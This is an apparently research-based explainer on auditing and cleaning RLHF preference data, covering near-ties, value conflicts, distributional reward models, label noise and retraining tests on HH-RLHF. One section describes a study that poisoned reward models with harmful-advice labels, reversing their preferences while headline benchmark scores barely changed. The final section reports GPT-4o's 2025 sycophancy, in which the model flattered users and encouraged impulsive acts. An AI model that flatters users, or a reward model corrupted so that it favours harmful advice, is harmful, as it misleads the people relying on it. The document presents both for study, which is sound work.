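Developers can also collect new labels where the policy and the reward model conflict. They rank several responses to a prompt by the policy's probability and again by reward, then count the pairs of responses that the two rankings put in opposite orders. This count is the Kendall tau distance. A high count may mean that neither model has learned enough about the subject, in which case new human judgements could correct both. It could also mean that the reward model has learned something the policy hasn't, so the count only helps developers choose which prompts to check.

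Extra labels do little to resolve an underspecified request. In the PostgreSQL example, annotators may keep splitting between the speech and the command prompt because each answer suits a different purpose. Adding a sentence to the request, such as "I want to practise commands", makes one answer clearly better. For a conflict of values, the developer has to decide which criterion comes first, write that into the instructions, and have annotators relabel the pair without seeing the old label.

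New instructions will probably raise agreement, but partly because annotators are following a rule they might not have chosen. The developer should relabel every older pair to which the rule applies. Otherwise the dataset will mix labels based on two sets of criteria, which the reward model can't distinguish.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response, so they can distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built two kinds in their study of diverging preferences.

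The first predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response. The difference between the rewards for A and B then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρ × σA × σB

The correlation ρ is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie, because people tend to judge similar responses alike. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' actual labels.

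Two pairs can both have a mean difference of zero but different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will see a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will see a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer A and another 23% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same margin.

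The second kind predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It measures disagreement as the product of the predicted shares for 1 and 5, which is highest when it predicts an even split between those two scores.

The table compares how well these models and ordinary ones predict annotators' choices and identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the second ability. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair without it, so 0.5 is chance.

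| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Shares of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The mean-and-variance model detects clashes without losing accuracy, while the other distributional model is about two points less accurate. An earlier mean-and-variance method, which ignored ties and preference strength, reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57 but only 53% to 57% accuracy. So the improvement seems to depend on using the annotators' full answers.

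Even 0.65 is too low to classify individual pairs. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, about 30% of the pairs flagged in the top-scoring tenth of HelpSteer2 would be strong clashes, compared with 15% in the whole dataset. That is enough to choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

The same scores can help clean up evaluations. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, and read the 50 that seemed most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. When a model answers a user, *DARC* (2026) uses disagreement estimates to choose the least disputed response among those with nearly the same expected value. This could favour bland answers over ones that some users would like much more.

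Training these reward models requires several labels per pair, which HH-RLHF lacks. A developer could train one on another dataset and apply it to HH-RLHF, but its estimates would reflect how much the other dataset's annotators disagreed.

### Removing minority views

Dropping disputed pairs can make a dataset look more unanimous than the people who labelled it. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer direct answers about a sensitive subject, 20% prefer cautious ones, and each pair has a single label. The reward margin that best fits these labels is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in favour of directness. A filter that removes every label that conflicts with the reward model's ranking would remove the 20% that favour caution. The remaining labels would all favour direct answers, so the fit would keep improving as the margin grew, without limit.

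The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues could study those samples only because they worked with the individual annotations. A developer who downloaded the original release could not have seen what the annotators disagreed about.

The objection is weaker when the disagreement comes from careless clicks, or when a pair differs only in layout. Keeping the minority's labels also doesn't give the minority what it wants, because a reward model with a single score still ranks the direct answer first. It does keep the gap between the two scores smaller, so the policy gets less extra reward for being direct when a cautious answer is better in some other way. Before deleting anything, a developer who knows who labelled each pair can check whether the filter removes a much larger share of some people's labels than of others'. Publishing the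 disputed pairs separately, with all their labels, is safer than deleting them.

### Whether difficult pairs teach more

Another objection is that near-ties may be the most useful pairs in the data. Active learning, which uses a model to help choose the examples people label, often selects the pairs whose ranking the model predicts with the least confidence. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) gives two reasons to train on such pairs. If the margin is never negative, the gradient is largest at a margin of zero, and the outcome is also most uncertain there.

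Both arguments assume that the label is informative. If people would split evenly on a pair, the labels' effects on the margin would cancel on average, and the model would learn nothing about which response is better. If the pair is hard for the model but easy for people, the label adds information that the model lacks. The margin can be near zero in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Qi and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. On three of four datasets, these policies scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, than policies trained on all the data. On UltraFeedback, both scored 18.4% after adjusting for length. Reward models trained on the same subsets had lower overall accuracy than those trained on the full data on three of the four datasets, and on one of them accuracy on reasoning questions fell from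 83.5% to 61.4%.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models on half the data, measured the loss on the other half, and dropped the 50% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest loss. The length-adjusted score on the same test rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model. Flipping labels that a reward model contradicted added less than one point, and smoothing all the labels made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. In a separate experiment, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

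The two papers rank pairs in nearly the same way. The loss is highest where the margin is lowest, and Qi and colleagues count negative margins as the smallest. So they keep the kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues throw away. If more than a tenth of the margins are negative, the selected tenth contains only pairs whose labels conflict with the selecting model's scores. Some of these pairs may be mislabeled, with margins far below zero, and others may be near-ties, with margins just below it.

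Differences in training settings and in the models used to select pairs may explain part of the conflict. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a random tenth of UltraFeedback scored 17.5%, within a point of one trained on the full dataset, so the choice of pairs mattered little there. UltraFeedback's labels also come from automatic scores, which can consistently favour one response where people would be divided. So neither paper shows what happens when a developer trains on pairs that people find ambiguous.

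Zhang, Jing and colleagues come closer to testing this on HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the pairs whose loss had fluctuated, many of which people also found hard to judge. On helpfulness, the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 47%, while a policy based on the full dataset won 32% and lost 25%. The first policy was still well behind on harmlessness, where it won 23% and lost 18%, compared with 40% and 21% for the full-dataset policy.

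Recent work on active learning doesn't make a strong case for seeking out uncertain pairs either. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), choosing uncertain pairs from Anthropic's data worked poorly at first but eventually matched the best method. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) avoids ambiguous comparisons because people's answers to them are unreliable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over random selection when training policies with DPO on newly generated responses, and active selection took about 20 times as long per cycle. However, its method chose uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest margins, so it doesn't directly test near-ties.

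The sensible response is to have several people label a sample of the pairs that are difficult for the model. Pairs they agree on are worth keeping and may be especially useful, but if they disagree about a pair, another label of the usual kind will teach the model very little.

### Five pairs and five decisions

The table applies these remedies to five pairs from earlier sections. A margin alone would not be enough to choose a remedy, since the flag pair and the necklace pair could both have a margin near zero and still need different treatment.

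| Pair | Class | Decision | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test: "That's a tough one" chosen over a paragraph of advice | Mislabelled | Flip the label | The reward models and the auditor may share a taste for longer answers |
| Pinning a murder on a homeless man: both replies help | Both responses bad | Drop it from the fine-tuning data, write a refusal and pair that with each reply | Dropping it everywhere loses a correct judgement about which reply is worse |
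| Shooting at a flag: a muddled reply chosen over a curt one | Near-tie | Record a tie, or smooth with α close to 0.5 | Some readers may really dislike the curt reply |
| Persuading a friend of atheism: a balanced reply chosen over an obliging one | Conflict of values | Rank the principles in the instructions and label again | The ranking overrules annotators who disagree with it |
| A gold or silver necklace: 53 words against 356 | Matter of taste | Collect at least five labels and train on the shares, or use a distributional reward model | The extra labels cost money, and a single score still favours the majority |

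## Testing whether cleaner data gives a better model

Flipping, dropping or relabelling pairs can fail to improve a model, or even make it worse. To find out whether cleaning helped, a developer has to train one model on the raw data and another on the cleaned data, then compare them. The comparison is difficult because the gains are often small and the test labels usually come from the same annotators whose training labels needed cleaning.

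### What a fair comparison needs

The test takes at least three kinds of training run, all with the same starting model, software, settings and number of steps.

| Run | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Every pair | Baseline |
| Cleaned | Flagged pairs flipped, dropped or relabelled | Measures the total effect of cleaning |
| Random deletion | The raw data minus as many random pairs as the cleaning removed | Shows whether it mattered which pairs were removed |

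Developers can easily forget the random-deletion run, but they need it because preference datasets contain a lot of redundancy. Shen and colleagues found that reward models needed only 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach more than 95% of their full accuracy. So if a model does just as well after 5% of its pairs are removed, that isn't evidence that those pairs were bad. The random pairs should come from the helpful and harmless parts in the same proportions as the flagged ones, or the two runs will also differ in their mix of topics.

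The developer needs to repeat each run with several random seeds, which change the order of the training data among other things, to tell a gain from ordinary variation between runs. The test set also has to be large enough to detect the gain. If two models disagree about 10% of the test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10/n), or about 0.34 percentage points with the 8,552 pairs in the HH-RLHF test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.5 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need around 31,000 pairs.

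Finally, someone has to check the test labels, preferably before training starts. People should judge a random sample of test pairs without seeing the labels, with the option to record a tie. If the model labeller that cleaned the training data also corrects the test data, the model trained on the cleaned data may score higher just because it has learned that labeller's preferences.

### Retraining on HH-RLHF

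The July 2026 paper *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, which flags labels that clash with those of similar pairs, directly tests whether cleaner data gives a better model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, with DPO on four versions of HH-RLHF. For two versions, they used the verdicts of their arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For another, they dropped nearly every flagged pair without consulting it. They never deleted the most unusual prompts. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test set, including 142 pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

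| Training data | Training pairs | All test pairs, original labels | All test pairs, corrected labels | The 142 reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors dropped | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.8% |
| Confirmed errors flipped where possible | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.4% |
| Flagged pairs dropped, no arbitrator | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.5% |

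The best overall gain is about half a point, or about 44 of 8,535 pairs. The best gain on the reversed pairs is 3.5 points, or five of 142. These gains came from different models, as flipping did best overall but gained only two of the reversed pairs.

The researchers trained the flipped version again with an earlier build of their software, and it scored 68.55% on the original labels. The two runs differ by 0.4 points, nearly as much as the gain from cleaning. The run that dropped confirmed errors also used the earlier build, so it should be compared with this second run. Dropping scored 0.2 points higher than flipping overall but got one fewer of the 142 pairs right, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either method.

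A further experiment trained models with five seeds on each of the uncleaned and flipped datasets. To save compute, all ten runs continued from one model that had already trained for 1,000 of the 1,254 steps. On the 142 reversed pairs, runs on flipped data averaged 71.9% and runs on uncleaned data 68.3%, and every run on flipped data beat every run on uncleaned data. Only 2 of the 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five would separate them this completely. On the whole corrected test set, the gain was only 0.15 points. Because the runs shared most of their training, the results understate both the effect of cleaning and the variation between independent runs.

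Gemini corrected labels in both the training and the test data, which could have favoured the cleaned models. That probably isn't the main reason they improved, because the model trained without any arbitrator's verdicts improved about as much, and 48 of the 50 additional pairs that the flipped model ranked correctly were outside the confirmed test errors. The more serious gap is that no model was trained with 8,344 random pairs removed, so nobody knows how one would have done.

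### Errors in the test set

To audit the test set, the researchers flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 wrong labels, including those it found in neighbouring pairs. The researchers then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38.

The count fell from 191 to 38 partly because Claude labeled far fewer pairs contradictory than Gemini did. If the other two models had assigned labels at random, at their usual rates, both would have confirmed about 17 of Gemini's 191 pairs. The actual number is roughly twice that, so the three models share some standard, but most of Gemini's labels remain open to dispute.

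The researchers also asked three language models which response was better in each pair and counted how often the models picked the one the annotator had rejected.

| Test pairs | Number | Qwen3.5-9B after DPO | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All usable pairs | 8,548 | 37.6% | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| Flagged, then cleared by Gemini | 275 | 60.7% | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Confirmed by Gemini | 191 | 79.1% | 83.2% | 72.8% |
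| Confirmed by at least two arbitrators | 118 | 88.1% | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Confirmed by all three | 38 | 92.1% | 94.7% | 86.8% |

On most of the confirmed errors, a model loses credit for choosing the response that the arbitrators prefer. The second row calls for some caution, because the models also rejected more than half of the labels that Gemini had cleared. The flagging method must therefore be selecting pairs on which language models and annotators disagree, whoever is right. The models may share a preference that the annotators didn't have. Human judgements of the 191 pairs would help settle this, but the researchers collected none.

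### Accuracy as a yardstick

Wrong test labels lower the scores of good models and hide part of any improvement. Let a be the share of test pairs on which a model picks the better response, and e the share of wrong labels. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Gemini judged the label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen test pairs. If all those labels are wrong (e = 0.184), a measured accuracy of 69% means a true accuracy of about 80%, and a true gain of one point appears as 0.63 points. If only a fifth of them are wrong, which is about the share of Gemini's confirmed errors that all three arbitrators accepted, true accuracy is about 71%. The difference between these two estimates is many times larger than the half-point gain from cleaning.

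Toss-ups lower scores too. If they make up a fifth of the test set, even a perfect model will score only about 90%.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern can also make a test rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models do equally well on all the other test pairs, but one agrees with the annotators on the 142 reversed pairs and the other agrees with Gemini. Under the original labels, the first model scores 1.7 points higher, more than three times the gain from cleaning. If Gemini is right about these pairs, the worse model gets the higher score. A developer should therefore report accuracy on the original labels, on the corrected labels and on the pairs with unchanged labels. Near-ties need a separate test that counts a small margin as correct.

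### Thirteen cleaning methods

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the average reward was lower than with no cleaning.

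Five of the methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips them. Removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. This makes sense if many of the suspect pairs are ambiguous or have two bad responses, since flipping can't repair either kind.

The most reliable method was to remove the pairs flagged by a majority of the six public reward models. It raised the average reward on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 7.29 and also helped on the other three datasets. Yeh and Li repeated this comparison with seven other training algorithms. Counting DPO, the method improved the reward in 30 of 32 cases, which partly compensates for the lack of repeated runs with different random seeds. With four other base models, it helped every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but lowered the reward in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so whether cleaning helps evidently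 depends on the dataset.

Two other methods in the benchmark come close to a deletion control because they keep only about 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety, without using the labels. On HH-RLHF they reached rewards of 6.72 and 6.77, higher than most of the methods that search for wrong labels. They also beat the uncleaned data on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Some of the benefit that developers credit to removing bad labels may therefore come from better prompts or less training. PrefCleanBench doesn't include a random-deletion run, which would help separate these explanations.

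Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20–30% of the data works best, but their results vary too much to support a precise figure. When they removed the HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest margins, the reward was 6.14 at 10%, 5.93 at 20%, 6.33 at 30% and 6.06 at 40%. On UltraFeedback, the same method lowered the reward at every level. The benchmark also measures the share of 200 prompts on which the cleaned model wins or ties, and this often gives a more favorable result than the reward. Because ties count, a share above 50% doesn't mean the cleaned model won more often than it lost.

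Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that a reward model scored the recorded choice higher than the rejected response on only 70–80% of the pairs in four open datasets. They built a mixture from these and a fifth dataset, selecting pairs by prompt quality and reward margin. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the mixture also changed the balance of tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to cleaner labels alone.

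### How much noise a model can tolerate

Shen and colleagues offer the best evidence that noise matters little. They randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. The models kept 92–95% of their accuracy on UltraFeedback and a dataset from LMArena, and 79–93% on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

These percentages understate the damage, because a model that guesses still gets 50%. If a reward model's accuracy is 70% with the original labels, keeping 90% of that accuracy means scoring 63%, a loss of 7 of its 20 points above chance. Keeping 79% would mean scoring 55% and losing about three quarters of those points.

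Accuracy also doesn't measure the loss of confidence that flipped labels cause, because most responses stay in the same order while the predicted probabilities move towards 0.5. Calibration error can't replace accuracy here, because a model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error but can't rank responses. Noise may even lower calibration error. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped.

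Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label errors affect the policy. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of correct labels, added errors at known rates, and trained a smaller model with DPO on summarization and dialogue. They repeated each experiment with five to ten seeds. They measured performance as the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response earned a higher reward than the starting model's.

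When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still outperformed its starting model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did worse than that model when 50% were.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the first added errors do modest damage and that further errors do much more. But Gao and colleagues added errors to labels that were correct by definition, whereas Shen and colleagues added them to real labels. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the share of wrong labels to 40% (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3). That may be why the added errors did more damage with HH-RLHF than with UltraFeedback.

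This curve also helps explain the small gain from retraining on HH-RLHF. When the researchers acted on confirmed errors, they changed or removed only about 2.4% of the pairs. On the gentle part of the curve, removing that much noise should improve performance by less than 2.4 points. The result is weak evidence of what correcting every wrong label would do.

Liu and colleagues changed far more labels. To make their cleaned dataset, CHH-RLHF, they reversed the human label whenever GPT-4 picked the other response in at least three of four attempts. This changed 27% of about 76,000 training pairs. They also removed another 5%, mostly pairs they called vague. After DPO on the cleaned data, the average reward on mixed test prompts rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia 2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA 7B. If the reward model that scored the responses follows the Bradley–Terry scale, those gains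 correspond to winning roughly 67% and 57% of comparisons. Cleaning seems to matter more here, but the researchers report only one result per model and did not compare cleaning with deleting pairs at random. The reward model was also trained on AI feedback, so it may give higher scores to the same kinds of response that GPT-4 picks.

The training data may also contain few conversations about harm. Liu and colleagues removed pairs whose chosen response was toxic, and these made up only 0.8% of the training pairs, compared with 39% of the harmless test set. Their experiment may therefore show little about cleaning the part of HH-RLHF with the worst responses.

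### Random flips and consistent leanings

Random flips are easy to tolerate because they don't favour any kind of response. If annotators prefer response A with probability p, and a share ε of all labels is flipped at random, A now wins with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

As long as the flip rate ε is below 0.5, p′ is above 0.5 whenever p is, so the better response still wins more often. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, p′ is 0.66, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. On average, the flips affect the loss in the same way as label smoothing, and they make the reward model less confident. They also slow learning, because the better response's lead over an even split is only 40% as large and the model needs about six times as much data to detect it equally well.

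Labelling errors that favour a style affect a reward model differently from random errors. Take 1,000 pairs in which one response is more eloquent, and suppose the more eloquent response is better in exactly half of them. A reward model whose only input is eloquence should give it no weight. Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If the 100 errors are random, about as many favour eloquence as oppose it, and the weight will typically be within about 0.04 of zero. If all 100 favour eloquence, the more eloquent response is labelled better in 600 pairs, and the weight is 0.41.

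As before, more data would shrink only the part of the weight that arises by chance. If the test labels lean the same way, rewarding eloquence will even raise measured accuracy. Ambiguous pairs are a likely source of such leanings.

None of the noise studies tested errors that consistently favour a style. Gao and colleagues compared purely random flips with two kinds of error that are more common when responses are close in quality, and found that all three did similar harm. This shows that when errors have no consistent direction, it matters little whether they fall on near-ties or on clear pairs.

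The type of label error did matter for cleaning. Dropping pairs with similar rewards helped when errors were concentrated on near-ties, but not when labels were flipped at random, because random flips are just as common in clear pairs. The filter used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer with an ordinary reward model should expect a smaller benefit. Stronger regularization, with either a higher β or more dropout, generally didn't help.

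Changing 1,000 LMArena labels that leaned the same way greatly improved a reward model's accuracy on safety questions. An October 2026 study tried the reverse.

### A thousand harmful pairs

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two strong public reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, always labelling the harmful response as chosen. One medical pair is about a two-year-old who has had a first seizure. The chosen response says an emergency visit is usually unnecessary, and the rejected one says a doctor needs to see her that day.

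They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, including law, sport and home repairs. As a control, they trained another version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was chosen. The table shows the results for the model based on Llama.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful response scored higher | Average score of harmful minus sound response |
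|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −37.1 |
| Politer of two sound medical answers | 9.5% | −3.0 |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | +2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | +3.6 |

Training on one subject therefore reversed the model's preferences in unrelated subjects. But its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8% to 78.5% after training on the medical data, and to 79.0% after the financial data. A developer who checked only the overall score could easily miss the change.

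These pairs were deliberately harmful, not ambiguous. Every label pointed the same way, and the fine-tuning data contained no sound judgements to oppose them. In HH-RLHF, wrong labels often point in different directions and are mixed with many more right ones, so the study doesn't show that ordinary labelling mistakes would reverse a reward model's preferences. Most of its results also come from single runs, and the researchers didn't train a policy with the altered reward models.

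The politeness control is closer to the problem of ambiguous entries. Both answers were sound, the original reward model scored them almost equally, and style determined the label in every pair. Training on these labels led the model to score harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs. Puri and Prakash note that the politer answers also tended to be less specific and that the harmful answers were more reassuring, which may explain the result. Reassurance would then be a spoiler feature that the model learned from near-ties between sound answers and applied to pairs that included harmful advice. Real annotators would rarely follow a style in every pair, so their labels should have a weaker effect.

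A developer can train one reward model on the raw data and another on the cleaned data, then test both on pairs in which the suspected style conflicts with the target feature, such as a reassuring but dangerous answer and a blunt but safe one. If cleaning has reduced the reward for reassurance, the second model should score the safe answer higher in more of these pairs, even if overall accuracy has barely changed.

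## Why the data and the reward model both need checking

Revel and colleagues conclude from their audit of HH-RLHF that researchers should scrutinize both the reward model and its training data. Their reasoning can be reconstructed from three premises, though they don't present it as a formal argument.

1. In RLHF, annotators' preferences reach the policy only through the reward model.
2. The labels settle the reward model's scores only where they are clear.
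3. Elsewhere, the base model's pretraining and the style of the responses settle the scores.

If these premises hold, the data and the reward model both need checking. The policy learns from the reward model's scores, which the labels only partly determine, so the scores can be wrong even when the data is clean. And a reward model that accurately reproduces its labels also reproduces the bad ones.

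### Values that bypass the reward model

Preferences can reach the policy without a reward model, as in DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference labels. Even when there is a separate reward model, developers first fine-tune the policy on example answers, and those examples can shape its values more than the preferences that follow.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced this in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. At intervals during training, they gave each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed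 the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

Preference training on UltraFeedback usually had less effect. The researchers call the effect minimal, which fits some of their figures better than others. Supportive answers on climate change rose by 1 point with DPO, but by 20 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO. The researchers attribute the generally weak effect to standard preference datasets, in which the chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same values. Such pairs are ambiguous about values even if one response is clearly better written. When the researchers made synthetic pairs whose responses differed in values, preference training reshaped the models, and the results varied by algorithm on the same data.

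An auditor who finds an unwanted value in a policy should also check the fine-tuning examples and the training algorithm. Standard RLHF still conveys preferences mainly through the reward model, so the argument for checking both the preference data and the reward model still holds, though less strongly.

### Values from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found evidence that pretraining influences the scores. They had ten leading reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every token (a word or part of one) in the model's vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success", with those of words about communion, such as "friends".

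Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models concerned communion and none concerned agency. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned communion and 2.3 concerned agency. The same difference between the families appears in the probabilities that the original Gemma and Llama models give these words before any preference training.

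To rule out differences in the preference data, they trained their own reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs on another dataset, more pairs reduced the gap, and about 100,000 seemed necessary to close most of it, though that figure may not apply elsewhere. Models based on Qwen still differed from the other two families even after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

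Preference datasets probably contain few pairs that address whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model's leaning remains. This supports the third premise, but it concerns questions that the labels don't address rather than pairs that annotators find hard to judge. One-word answers are also unlike what people usually ask chatbots for. If developers build the policy and the reward model on the same base model, the leaning can affect the trained policy through both its starting point and the reward.

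Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, looked for a similar effect in policies. In their test, a model chooses what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They estimated from many such choices how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained eight policies, combining two base models, two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms. The base model had a more persistent effect than the dataset or the algorithm. However, the four PPO runs used a ready-made reward model regardless of the dataset, so the preference labels could affect those policies only through the initial fine-tuning on chosen responses. The comparison therefore probably understates the influence of preference data.

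Earlier sections gave evidence for the role of style, such as Wu's finding that scores followed length even when the labels held no information. The second premise needs a qualification too, because reward models' scores contradict some clear labels, particularly when similar pairs are labeled the other way. A clear label therefore determines a score only if the rest of the data supports it.

### How people, reward models and policies rank principles

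Buyl and colleagues tried to follow annotators' priorities through the whole pipeline. Whenever two principles favoured different responses, they recorded which principle the annotator had sided with. They then gave each principle a weight w so that

P(annotator sides with principle 1 over principle 2) = sigmoid(w₁ − w₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses.

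In the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the principles with the most weight in the human labels were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low. The researchers computed the same ranking for reward models and language models, then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that were in the opposite order from the human ranking. Identical rankings would score 0%, and unrelated rankings would score about 50%.

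| Compared with the human labels | HH-RLHF, harmless part | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B policy, before RLHF | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B policy, after RLHF | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B policy, before RLHF | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral 7B policy, after RLHF | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
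| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The two reward models that the researchers trained themselves follow the human ranking fairly closely. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotators' safety labels differ from their general preferences by 32.1%, and both reward models are closer to those preferences than the safety labels are. But both models disagree with about a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels, so a good match on the ranking can still hide many contradicted labels.

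The policies seem to match the human ranking much less closely, and Buyl and colleagues suggest that RLHF may not be enough to pass annotators' priorities on to them. But the policies were about as far from that ranking before RLHF. The training mostly failed to bring them closer, and the small increases in agreement are within the margin of error.

The test itself may be part of the problem, because the researchers asked each policy which of two responses was better, although RLHF had trained it to write responses, not compare them. On HH-RLHF, the Llama policy went against a consensus of principles 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The Mistral policy did so 9% of the time on HH-RLHF and 60% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Such large swings suggest that the small models handled the question badly. Finding out whether priorities get lost between the reward model and the policy would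 require examining what the policies write.

### The thumbs-up in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

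A thumbs-up, like a preference label, doesn't record the reason for the choice, so it doesn't show whether the user found an answer correct or merely pleasing. OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses. It believes the changes in its April 2025 GPT-4o update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

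Combining reward signals can teach a policy to flatter even when the primary signal has no fault. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs-up/down signal scores it 2 points below. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.6, it trails by 0.2, and the policy learns to flatter. An auditor who examined each signal separately would miss this, because the result depends on how the developer combines them.

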